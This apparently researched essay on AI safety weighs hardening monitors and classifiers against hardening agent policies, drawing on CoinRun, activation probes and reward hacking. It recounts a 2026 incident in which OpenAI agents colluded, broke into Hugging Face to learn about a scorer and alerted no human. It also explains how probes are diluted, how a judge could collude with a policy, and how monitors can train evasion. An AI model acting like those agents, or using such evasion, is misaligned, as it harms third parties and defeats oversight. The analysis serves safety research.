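# Making AI monitors and safeguards robust versus making the AI policy itself robust

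## Policies, monitors, classifiers and refusals: what robustness means for each

In machine learning, robustness is how well a system keeps working when conditions differ from its training or when someone tries to make it fail. Research on robustness began largely with image classifiers and now extends to language models, robots and software agents. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists robustness as one of four research problems, alongside monitoring (identifying hazards), alignment (steering systems towards the right objectives) and systemic safety (reducing hazards in the wider setting where people use the systems).

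More robustness is good for most systems, but if an agent has learned a wrong goal, making its competence more robust makes it better at pursuing that goal. One proposal is to make the safeguards robust instead: the monitors and classifiers that check an agent, the reward models that help train it, and the refusals that keep it from assisting with harmful requests. Whether this helps depends on what "robust" means for each one, and the safeguards fail in quite different ways.

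### Policies and the conditions they meet

A policy is the trained model that chooses actions or writes outputs, such as the language model behind a chatbot. People usually call it an agent when it acts over many steps, for example by working through a series of websites to book a trip.

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system met in training and those it meets in use, as when a driving system trained in dry weather meets snow. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use "out-of-distribution" for data collected at a different time from the training data, and possibly under different conditions or in a different environment. A shift can happen without anyone intending it, whereas an adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen because it makes the system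 fail. Examples in the taxonomy include stop signs altered so that a car's vision system classes them as speed limit signs. Gleave and McLean, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), trace such inputs for image classifiers back to 2013 and add that the best classifiers were still vulnerable nearly a decade later.

A researcher can test how well a system handles a shift in its inputs by sampling new situations and averaging the results. An average is of little use against an attacker, who will look for the one input in a million that works and use it repeatedly. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the system fail and train it to respond correctly to them, for example by labelling altered stop signs as stop signs.

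Adversarial inputs to language models are mostly text. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack in which the user tries to get around restrictions on the system's outputs. A prompt injection exploits the way these systems combine trusted instructions and untrusted text in a single input. The attacker is often a third party who puts the text in something the system reads for the user, such as an email containing commands for the assistant that manages the inbox.

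### Competence and goal

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot in twelve office buildings. The robot uses the lifts to collect parcels from various floors and bring them to the reception desk, which is just inside the main entrance in all twelve buildings. The company then sends the robot to a building where reception is on the third floor.

The robot might mistake a glass wall for an open passage and get stuck. In that case it lacks capability robustness, because its competence did not carry over. Or it might steer smoothly round people and furniture, but stop just inside the main entrance and leave the parcels on an empty floor. In that case its competence carried over, but it lacks goal robustness. It had learned to bring parcels to the entrance, and in the twelve earlier buildings nobody could distinguish that from the intended goal.

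Researchers call the robot's failure at the entrance goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) contains the first experimental demonstrations and describes the failure as an agent keeping its capabilities out of distribution while pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) offers a more exact definition, which it calls provisional. In the new setting, the model must have the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour must be inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other one. The robot meets this definition because it can use lifts and find desks, it did not go to reception, and its route fits the goal of reaching the entrance. If it had never learned to use a lift, the same episode would count as a failure of capability. The definition does not require the model to have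 desires, or even an internal representation of a goal.

In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) proposed treating robustness as two axes, capability and alignment, instead of the usual single scale. Mikulik conceded that researchers can compute a single robustness score from the drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar settings, but have no obvious way to measure the two axes separately.

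One reader of the note asked whether every capability failure is also a goal failure, since a classifier whose objective is to classify pandas accurately fails at that objective when it errs on a doctored picture of a panda. A commenter replied with the example of robots that plan by searching through possible movements. In new surroundings, these robots often do badly by the reward function their programmers wrote because the search is too hard, and it is more natural to call that a loss of competence. The same commenter thought that experiments with fine-tuning or prompting can often settle which kind of failure it is, presumably because a little of either brings out an ability that was already there. The boundary is therefore blurred, but the glass wall and the deserted entrance are still clear cases on either side of it.

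### Monitors

A monitor is a separate system that reads a policy's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activations and flags or blocks what it classes as harmful. An input classifier examines the prompt, and might stop a request for help with a chemical weapon before the policy answers. An output classifier examines the answer, and might cut it off partway through. Some harmful answers look innocent without the question, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced this pair with an "exchange classifier". It assesses the prompt first, then assesses each part of the answer alongside the prompt while the policy is still writing.

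An activation probe is another kind of monitor. As a language model processes text, it computes a set of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small model trained on those numbers. For example, McKenzie and colleagues used probes to detect high-stakes conversations in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). The policy computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe.

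The simplest version, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe as a baseline, takes the activations *x* of each token, multiplies them by a learned list of weights *w*, and averages over the *n* tokens of the text:

score = (1/*n*) × (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)

The system adds a constant, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and flags the text if that number exceeds a threshold.

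A distribution shift can defeat such a probe without any attacker. In an invented example, each token of a harmful passage scores +4, each ordinary token scores −1, and the system flags any text whose average is above zero. A prompt with 50 harmful and 50 ordinary tokens averages +1.5, so the system flags it. If the same 50 harmful tokens appear in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average falls to −0.975 and the prompt passes. Kramár and colleagues designed a probe that uses the highest-scoring token instead of an average to prevent this kind of dilution. A change in the policy can also make the probe less accurate, since the policy supplies the probe's input. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) treats the two problems separately, stating that probes can degrade on new data even when the model stays fixed and that moving a probe to another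 model adds a further shift.

A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces misses but raises false alarms, and a monitor with a low enough threshold is useless because it flags everything. A claim that a monitor is robust therefore needs both rates, measured under new conditions at a threshold the developers fixed beforehand. Kramár and colleagues, for example, choose the threshold on one collection of prompts and report errors on other collections, including long documents, multi-turn conversations and known jailbreaks. They give the most weight to false alarms when choosing the threshold.

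That weighting makes sense because nearly all the traffic on a public service is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier system of classifiers refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, enough to limit its practical use, while their own flagged 0.05%. In a million ordinary exchanges, those rates would mean 3,800 and 500 interruptions. False alarms also matter where people review the flags. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for detectors that raise few of them because operators who receive too many suffer alarm fatigue.

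### Reward models and refusals

A reward model scores a policy's outputs, and the policy is trained on those scores. For example, a developer might train a reward model on people's judgements of chatbot answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The reward model fails when it gives a high score to an output that people would reject, or a low score to one they would want.

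*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives examples of how such mistakes shape a policy's behaviour. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a policy to grab a ball with a claw. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball, and the human supervisors rewarded it. Chatbots trained against reward models have likewise produced text that the reward model scores very highly but human raters score badly.

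Hendrycks and colleagues place this under adversarial robustness, even though no hostile person is involved. A policy trained to raise its score tends to end up exploiting the score's errors, as an attacker would. Gleave and McLean group reward models with overseers and auditing tools as "helper" systems, which help train or check the main model.

Refusal training changes the policy itself so that it declines harmful requests, such as a request for malware. The policy may still comply with a harmful request, typically under a jailbreak, and Kramár and colleagues judge current training methods too weak to rely on alone. It may also refuse a legitimate request, such as one from a network administrator who wants to check a company's own server. This mistake is easy to make in computer security, where harmful requests closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones. These two errors correspond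 to a monitor's misses and false alarms, but a policy usually has no threshold to adjust, so a developer who wants a different balance has to retrain it or rewrite its instructions.

### Sorting by component and sorting by what generalizes

Robustness projects differ in the component they change and in what their developers want to carry over to new conditions.

| Kind of project | Component changed | What should generalize | What failure looks like |
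|---|---|---|---|
| Training an agent on more varied environments | Policy | Competence | The agent gets stuck in a new setting |
| Hardening an output classifier | Monitor | Detection | Harmful answers pass, or harmless ones trigger the filter |
| Hardening a reward model | Reward model | Detection of bad outputs that look good and, through training, the policy's goal | Bad outputs earn high scores |
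| Refusal training | Policy | Detection of harmful requests and the goal of declining them | The policy complies, or refuses harmless requests |
| Resistance to injected instructions | Policy | Goal (keeping to the user's task) | The policy carries out commands hidden in an email |
| Adversarial training against harmful goals | Policy | Goal | The policy behaves well on the training cases and harmfully elsewhere |

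Detection is also a competence, but it gets its own label because a monitor uses it only to flag or block, whereas an agent uses its competence to pursue whatever goal it has. The separation is weaker inside a policy, because the ability to recognise a harmful request is in the same weights as the model's other abilities.

The row on varied environments also depends on what the developers vary. If the delivery company adds buildings with new kinds of flooring, the robot drives better but still unloads at the entrance. Adding a few buildings with reception upstairs would also correct the goal. Resistance to injected instructions can involve either the policy or a monitor, depending on the method. Vassilev and colleagues list training methods that teach a model to trust some parts of its prompt over others, but they also list detectors for the same attacks, and a developer who chooses a detector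 is working on a monitor.

Four of the six kinds of project change the policy, but only training on varied environments is mainly about the agent's competence. Researchers who worked on monitors and left policies alone would therefore rule out refusal training, resistance to injected instructions and adversarial training against harmful goals, while researchers who avoided only work on competence could still do all three.

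The mismatch between function and location is clearest in refusals, which serve as a safeguard against harmful output but are stored in the policy's own weights. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues has an entry for fine-tuning that removes a model's refusal behaviour or other model-level safety measures. A customer who fine-tunes a model on a provider's servers may remove its refusals this way and still face the provider's output classifier. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifier, but the refusals remain until someone trains them away. If training has given the policy a harmful goal, the refusals and the goal share the same weights, so a developer cannot count on the refusals as an independent check.

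## The worry that a more robust agent pursues a wrong goal more competently

Vladimir Mikulik wrote *2-D Robustness* while working with Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and Joar Skalse on a longer report, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). That report dealt with the possibility that training produces what they called a mesa-optimiser, a model that itself searches for ways to reach some objective. This objective may differ from the base objective, which training uses to score the model.

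Mikulik argues that training selects a mesa-optimiser because it does well on the base objective, so developers can expect it to act competently and produce results they want in familiar situations. In an unfamiliar situation, like the delivery robot, it can fail by getting stuck or by competently doing the wrong thing. It scores badly either way, so developers can't tell from the score alone which failure occurred.

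Mikulik considered competent failures more dangerous in general. He gave the example of a model that remains competent when people try to switch it off, and so might hinder them. He connected this distinction to that of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who had called incompetent failures benign and competent ones malign.

Suppose a company trains a software agent to resolve customer complaints, but the agent instead learns the goal of getting complaints marked as closed. The company then moves to new complaint-handling software. An agent that can't operate the new software leaves complaints open, and somebody soon notices. An agent that copes well with unfamiliar software may find that it can close complaints without answering them, and the company's figures will look excellent. Making the agent better with new software would have helped if its goal were to resolve complaints,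 but given its actual goal, more customers get no answer.

Mikulik concluded that robust capabilities are good only to the extent that alignment is equally robust. He added that people might prefer some systems to become totally confused in a new situation rather than competently do the wrong thing.

The argument also applies to models that do not run an internal search. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy can competently pursue a wrong goal without being a mesa-optimiser (a model that does run such a search), and their experiments use ordinary game-playing agents. They credit Mikulik's note and the longer report as perhaps the first works to separate the two failures explicitly.

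### The CoinRun experiment

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels generated by a program, with enough variety that an agent could not succeed by memorising routes. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in a random place that the agent could reach.

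The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, handling enemies and obstacles as well as before. The reward had been correct throughout training, but "go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same points, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn.

A character that runs to the right through a level will hit some coins by accident, so the share of coins collected does not reliably show what goal it has. Langosco and colleagues allowed for this by working out how often an agent would collect a coin that it could not see. Even agents that had only met coins at the end of the level missed the coin less often than that comparison would predict, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, makes a similar comparison. After 200 million timesteps of training on 100,000 levels, a standard agent collected the moved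 coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that the extra 3.63 points could come entirely from learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, since the agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it. Anyone who looked only at the score could take those points for progress towards the intended goal when they may reflect greater competence at the wrong one, a confusion that a second axis is supposed to prevent.

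More varied training changed the result only when it varied the coin's position. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels, and found that a share of just 2% greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin. When Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level found coins anywhere.

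The correction was not as easy in every game. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. Results improved as it grew, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner had stopped perfectly predicting where the cheese was well before then. In another game, agents earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The agents trained where keys were scarce, and when keys were plentiful they went out of their way to collect them all, including the half they couldn't use.

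The variety of the levels did not prevent any of this. The games come from Procgen, a suite whose designers varied the levels so that agents would learn general skills. Langosco and colleagues list this variety as a precondition of goal misgeneralization, because an agent trained without it tends to memorise sequences of actions that stop working when anything changes. The other precondition is a proxy, an easier goal that coincides with the intended one in training but not later. The training that made the agents' competence robust therefore also allowed them to run so reliably past the coin. The experiment establishes that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal even when it was trained with a correct reward. Missing a coin in a game harms nobody, and whether such a failure is dangerous depends on what the agent is able to do.

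### Whether behaviour can reveal the goal

Mikulik's two-axis picture depends on an observer being able to tell a failure of competence from a failure of goal. In the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, a reader raised a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that seems to undermine this. If an observer watches an agent that plans badly and works out which goal would make its behaviour optimal, the answer will differ from the goal the agent was given. The character that runs past the coin could be competently seeking the right-hand wall or incompetently seeking the coin. The reader asked why two axes are better than one if the behaviour fits both accounts.

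The reply was that the result rules out only the naive method, in which the observer works from behaviour alone, with no further assumptions. People constantly draw on more than that, and they can often tell whether somebody failed through incompetence or because they had other aims.

Experimenters can also create situations in which the rival accounts predict different behavior. Langosco and colleagues could not tell whether their agent's goal was to move right or to reach the wall at the end, so they made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went straight through and kept moving right.

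They also proposed a formal test. It compares two explanations for the path τ that a policy takes through a new environment. Either something that seeks a reward *R* produced the path, or some fixed program *d* with no particular goal did. Each explanation gets a probability, averaged over all the candidates:

p_agent(τ) = Σ over *R* of p(τ | *R*) × prior(*R*)

p_device(τ) = Σ over *d* of p(τ | *d*) × prior(*d*)

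A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the policy earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is higher than p_device on average. In a small grid world, the researchers' test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when it walked to the place where the goal had been in training. The probability was 0.0674 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved.

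The test worked there because the researchers could list every possible goal, one for each square. They concede that choosing a sensible prior over goals is hard in general, and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Armstrong and Mindermann's point still holds, since the prior is the kind of extra assumption they showed is needed.

A single training run also produced two different wrong goals, which makes it harder to speak of "the" goal. The training method used a policy that acts and a critic that estimates how promising each situation is. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall, but the policy ran through that wall.

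The objection is most serious for measurement. One of Mikulik's readers suggested measuring capability robustness by inferring a reward function from a system's behaviour in new conditions, then counting how much training a fresh system needs to do equally well on it. But Armstrong and Mindermann question that inference. For the same reason, it is hard to verify that a project improved an agent's competence without changing its goal. The worry itself does not depend on identifying the agent's exact goal. We can tell that the agent that closes complaints unanswered is dangerous if it keeps acting effectively and the effects are not the intended ones.

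### Harm from incompetence

Langosco and colleagues write that failures of capability carry only the risk of accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a mathematical version of this contrast and illustrate it with two hypothetical robots. The first is a humanoid robot controlled by a randomly initialised neural network, which falls over and lies there. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward function. It does everything in its power to bring about whatever the function scores highly, and the result may look nothing like the world as people know it.

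To make this precise, they score outcomes by the designers' true preferences, on a scale from −1 to 1. V₀ is the best expected score for a policy that contains no information about either the environment or those preferences. V̄ is the best expected score when a fully capable agent maximises a reward function that contains no such information, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the score in that case. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V†, which has to satisfy

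V̄ + σ̄/2 ≤ V† ≤ V₀

As an invented example, let V₀ be 0.5, V̄ be 0.02 and σ̄ be 0.04. The threshold can then be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.5. The ignorant policy never falls below the threshold, while the capable agent with an arbitrary goal, which averages 0.02, always does.

Real designers supply some information about what they want, but Marklund and colleagues argue that it won't be enough if the objective is fixed and judges an agent by outcomes alone. They find that a sufficiently capable agent then tends to cause catastrophe unless the designers convey a prohibitively large amount of information. The remaining option is to limit the agent's capability, and limiting it by the right amount gives valuable outcomes as well as safe ones. This is close to Mikulik's remark about preferring a confused system. The argument concerns wrong reward functions rather than goal misgeneralization, but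 it should also apply to an agent that learned an equally poor goal from a correct reward, because the damage comes from capably pursuing a goal that leaves out most of what people care about.

Incompetence is safe in this model because somebody else keeps things running. Marklund and colleagues use the example of a coding agent for an energy grid that people already manage. An agent that made random changes would struggle to get even one of them accepted, and the power would stay on. If the agent already controlled the switches, random output could cause a blackout. A driving system that fails in snow at motorway speed can kill people without having any goal, and one that misreads altered stop signs gives an attacker a way to cause a crash. "Benign" is an unfortunate word for such failures, but they differ from malign ones in that nothing in the system works to prolong the failure or to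 stop people from correcting it.

Some kinds of competence also protect bystanders, whatever the agent's goal. A delivery robot that takes parcels to the wrong floor should still avoid the people on the way, and making it clumsier would not correct its deliveries. Mikulik's conclusion is too strong for this kind of competence. It fits better when new competence extends an agent's reach, for example by letting it access more of a company's computers or evade its supervisors more easily.

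### Competence that companies will build anyway

An agent that gets stuck loses customers, so the companies that sell agents have a strong reason to make them robustly competent, whether or not safety researchers help. The commenter who answered the point about Armstrong and Mindermann expected something similar on technical grounds, since capability failures might go away as models get larger, while alignment failures get worse. If either argument is right, a safety researcher who works on competence changes only when it improves. Suppose a company would have fixed its agent's trouble with unfamiliar software in eighteen months, and a safety team's published method lets it do so in twelve. The team is then responsible for what the more competent agent does during those six months, both good and bad.

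If companies would have made agents more competent anyway, it is unfair to blame safety research for all of the danger. But this is a poor defence of the research, because it means the research also did less good, and the team could have worked on something that companies had less reason to pay for. The agent is also just as dangerous either way. If robust competence is coming regardless, it matters more whether the agent's goal is robust too, and there is less time to find out.

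The reply is weaker where there is little commercial demand. Customers notice an agent that fails every day, but they may never encounter the rare failures that adversarial training looks for. If a safety team fixes such failures in an agent's competence, the agent may improve much sooner than it otherwise would have. The potential harm depends on how much of the improvement from adversarial training is in capability.

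### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on August 26. The agents worked competently for days toward something nobody had asked for, in a setting far removed from a video game.

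OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of test software through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks can't be done in the intended way. OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation, but some of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and agents that were running out of budget handed their notes to successors. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and the rest were instances of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

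The agents seem mainly to have been after information about the scorer, the program that would decide whether they had passed. Within hours they had worked out what the flags must be, but they had concluded from the benchmark's paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so submitting the flags would have been enough to pass. METR had an AI system sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack, allowing several motives for each. It tagged 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. When it had to pick one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%.

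Those counts are uncertain because METR did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail, and it warns that its AI analysts may have described the agents too charitably. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

The instructions allowed agents to exploit only the specified weakness, and agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the task, so misunderstanding the task does not explain the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined in. Agents still observed some limits. One agent vetoed another's plan to email a dataset's owner, saying it would be social engineering, and the other agent dropped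 the plan. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

The behaviour partly fits the definition of goal misgeneralization in Shah and colleagues' paper. The agents could not have completed the impossible tasks, but they clearly could have stayed within the permitted target and reported that they had failed. Their behaviour was instead consistent with the goal of getting a pass. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a badly specified reward by how well the model scores on the reward it was trained with. A model that exploits a bad reward function scores well, whereas a model with a misgeneralized goal scores badly. The relevant score here is therefore the training reward, not the benchmark result, and two different training histories could have produced the same behaviour. If training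 sometimes rewarded cheating, the agents learned what was rewarded, and the reward was badly specified. If training rewarded only honest solutions, then solving the task and satisfying the scorer always went together, just as the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned the wrong one of the two goals.

There are hints of both a faulty reward and misgeneralization. According to METR, OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training as early as May, so the conduct was not entirely new when it appeared in the evaluation. If it helped those agents earn reward, that would point to a fault in the reward. However, some agents ended their own runs early or risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Pursuit of an individual score explains this poorly, even though some of these agents had concluded that their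 own chances were already ruined. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If that habit spread to cooperating with unfamiliar agents who were planning a break-in, it would be a fairly pure case of misgeneralization.

METR could not settle this because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, although METR had asked for that kind of inquiry beforehand. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists among its questions whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced it. The answer would affect the remedy, since a faulty reward calls for a better one, while a misgeneralized goal calls for training in which doing honest work differs from winning the scorer's approval.

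The cause matters less for Mikulik's worry. The agents kept up a complicated joint effort for days under conditions nobody had designed for them. If they had been easier to discourage, most would have given up at the first impossible task. Their competence had limits, since they never found a general way to fool the scorer and spent most of their effort trying to get past a check that did not exist. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that screen GPT-5.6 Sol for dangerous computer activity, because the benchmark was meant to measure that activity. METR did not test whether the classifiers would have stopped the attack, but thinks they would likely have blocked many of its steps. People who propose hardening monitors and classifiers instead of agents have this kind of protection in mind.

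## The case for putting robustness work into monitors and classifiers

The classifiers that OpenAI switched off before the Hugging Face break-in could not have taken part in the attack. A program that reads commands and flags some as dangerous cannot use stolen credentials, and making it harder to fool does not change that. Supporters of work on monitors and classifiers think this answers the worry about robustly competent agents with wrong goals, because the robustness that may be dangerous in such an agent should be safe in the systems that check it.

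### Main systems and helpers

Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, he and McLean distinguish the main system, which acts in the world, from the helper systems that train or check it. Their best guess is that a moderately resourced attacker can exploit any current machine learning system that does something non-trivial, including the helpers. The danger then depends on whether the main system can exploit its helper and whether it has an incentive to.

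The main system's ability to exploit the helper depends on the computing power available for finding an exploit and on the information it has about the helper. It might have only general information about how developers evaluate models, or it might be able to query the helper or even read its weights and source code. The incentive to exploit the helper is strongest when the helper's score is the reward in training, since training then favours whatever exploits the score's errors. A model may also have an incentive if it can detect that people are testing it and has aims that depend on passing.

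Gleave and McLean rated five approaches to alignment in this way. They call the ratings subjective.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
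| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In scalable oversight, AI systems help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone. In debate, for example, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers and a judge decides between them. Scalable oversight gets the same rating as an ordinary reward model because training still rewards whatever wins the AI helper's approval.

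Imitation learning trains a model to copy human demonstrations, so the model gains little by fooling anyone, but its performance is limited to about the human level. Iterated distillation and amplification tries to exceed that limit by letting an imitation-trained model answer hard questions with help from copies of itself, then training a new model to reproduce the results. The model has an incentive to avoid asking its copies questions that would make them fail. But it is also in a good position to find its own weak points, and an error in one answer could spread to every answer that depends on it.

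Auditing tools examine a finished model, for example by searching for inputs that make it misbehave, and the model earns no reward for deceiving them. Gleave and McLean still rate the model's incentive to deceive them as medium, partly because a company is unlikely to abandon an expensive model after one failed audit. The company will probably adjust the training and test again, and each round is another chance to produce a model that passes without being safe. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes a similar effect for monitors. If developers choose between versions of a model partly by how often each one sets off a monitor, they may accidentally choose one that hides its behaviour better. DeepMind expects this effect to be minor in practice and the benefits of monitoring to outweigh it.

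Gleave and McLean worry most about weak helpers because a helper's mistakes can make the main system misaligned. They think an aligned main system that other people can exploit would not necessarily be dangerous. Suppose a fraudster tricks an aligned complaints agent into refunding things nobody bought. The company loses money, but the agent has no reason to resist being fixed and may help with the fix. If the agent has instead learned to fool the reward model that trains it, the company has an agent with the wrong goal and can't count on its help in fixing the problem.

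They make exceptions for very powerful systems. A hostile state might trick an aligned system into acting against the people it serves, and an aligned system that is easy to exploit might be unable to hold misaligned ones in check. But a commenter on the essay suggested that weaknesses in the main system can be useful, because people might jailbreak it into admitting that it had already broken into a server. Gleave agreed that such weaknesses can be desirable in a main system, but not in a helper. He thought they might help only briefly, because a system dangerous enough to need this kind of test may soon be able to harden itself.

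### The argument and its critics

The case for choosing classifiers has four premises:

1. A classifier pursues nothing in the world. It reads text or activations and returns a score.
2. Its competence is the safety property that people want. A classifier that still recognises theft in unfamiliar conditions is a better safeguard, whereas an agent that still works well in unfamiliar conditions may be a better thief.
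3. When a classifier fails, the harm comes from another system or person. The classifier only lets it through.
4. Hardening a classifier adds little to the agent's competence.

If all four are true, developers can reduce the harm done by an agent with a wrong goal without making the agent better at pursuing it.

Hendrycks and Woodside (2022), in the fifth post of a series on what they call Pragmatic AI Safety, define their terms in a way that fits this argument. They use "robustness" for reducing vulnerability to hazards that come from outside a model and "alignment" for reducing hazards within it. They also borrow a formula from the study of industrial accidents:

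risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

In these terms, making a monitor detect trouble earlier reduces exposure, and making it harder to fool reduces vulnerability. Neither removes the hazard, which is the agent's wrong goal.

It's easy to accept that a probe has no goals, since it only multiplies activations by a list of weights. This is less obvious for a monitor that is itself a large language model and can reason about what it reads. DeepMind's plan says that such a "judge" might be misaligned, but that it has far fewer ways to affect the world because it only evaluates outputs. The main remaining danger is collusion, in which the judge deliberately ignores the policy's bad behaviour. The judge would have to do this reliably, since flagging even half the cases would probably be enough to expose the policy or train the behaviour away. Developers can therefore test for collusion by planting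 invented failures that look like real ones and checking whether the judge reports them.

This test could still miss a judge and policy that had settled on some rare feature of the input as a signal for the judge to overlook misbehavior. Hendrycks and Woodside list a stronger criticism, that any two intelligent agents able to reason about each other will necessarily collude, which would make hardening a monitor against the policy useless. That claim seems too strong, because two systems that can reason about each other don't necessarily share an aim, and even when they do, collusion is difficult because both must reliably stay silent.

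Whether a competent classifier is what people want depends on what its developers taught it to detect. A monitor can be very hard to fool and still enforce the wrong standard. Critics also dispute the claim that hardening a classifier adds little to the agent's capabilities, since the same methods or data might improve the agent too. The whole argument assumes that developers can make classifiers robust enough to matter, which is also disputed and depends on how classifiers perform against skilled attackers.

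People who would rather make the agent's own goals robust can accept all four premises and still object. Even if the classifier works perfectly, the agent behind it still has the wrong goal, and the company is relying on a single barrier. Hendrycks and Woodside describe a similar objection to anomaly detectors, which raise an alarm when a system does something unusual. The objection is that these detectors protect people from a dangerous model but don't prevent anyone from building one.

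The premise about failure has exceptions even for a simple filter. A false alarm does harm when it stops a network administrator from repairing a server. Interrupting an agent can also be dangerous if it is in the middle of a task such as driving a car. Developers can reduce these problems by choosing the threshold and the response carefully. A larger exception arises when developers use the classifier to train the policy.

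### Filtering outputs and supplying the reward

A helper can supply the signal that trains a policy or filter what the finished policy does. DeepMind's plan uses the term "judge" for both the reward model in training and the monitor in use. Hendrycks and Woodside give a separate reason for robustness in each role. During training, one AI system may represent human values and score another system that tries to raise its score, so the scoring system has to withstand optimisation. Once AI systems are in use, people and machines will watch for destructive behaviour, and the monitors will have to withstand adversaries.

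Suppose the complaints agent from earlier sometimes marks a complaint as resolved when it isn't, and a classifier catches 98 out of 100 of these false claims. It misses the two in which the agent has also forged a thank-you note from the customer. If the company only uses the classifier to filter the finished agent's claims, 2% of the false ones get through. Now suppose the company uses the classifier's verdict as a penalty in training. The agent loses reward for ordinary false claims but not for those with forged notes, so training makes forged notes more common. Eventually nearly every false claim may come with one, and the unchanged classifier would miss nearly all of them.

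In this second case, the classifier let harm through and also helped to teach the agent forgery, so the third premise is false for reward models. The first premise is also less reassuring, because training with a reward model that has no aims can still give another system an unwanted aim.

Recent experiments support the distinction. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used monitors to penalise a small language model whenever it cheated on its training tasks. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. It mattered more whether the model could easily adapt to the monitor or learn a pattern in its errors. A larger penalty suppressed more cheating but also taught the model more evasion, so developers can't fix a weak monitor simply by increasing the penalty.

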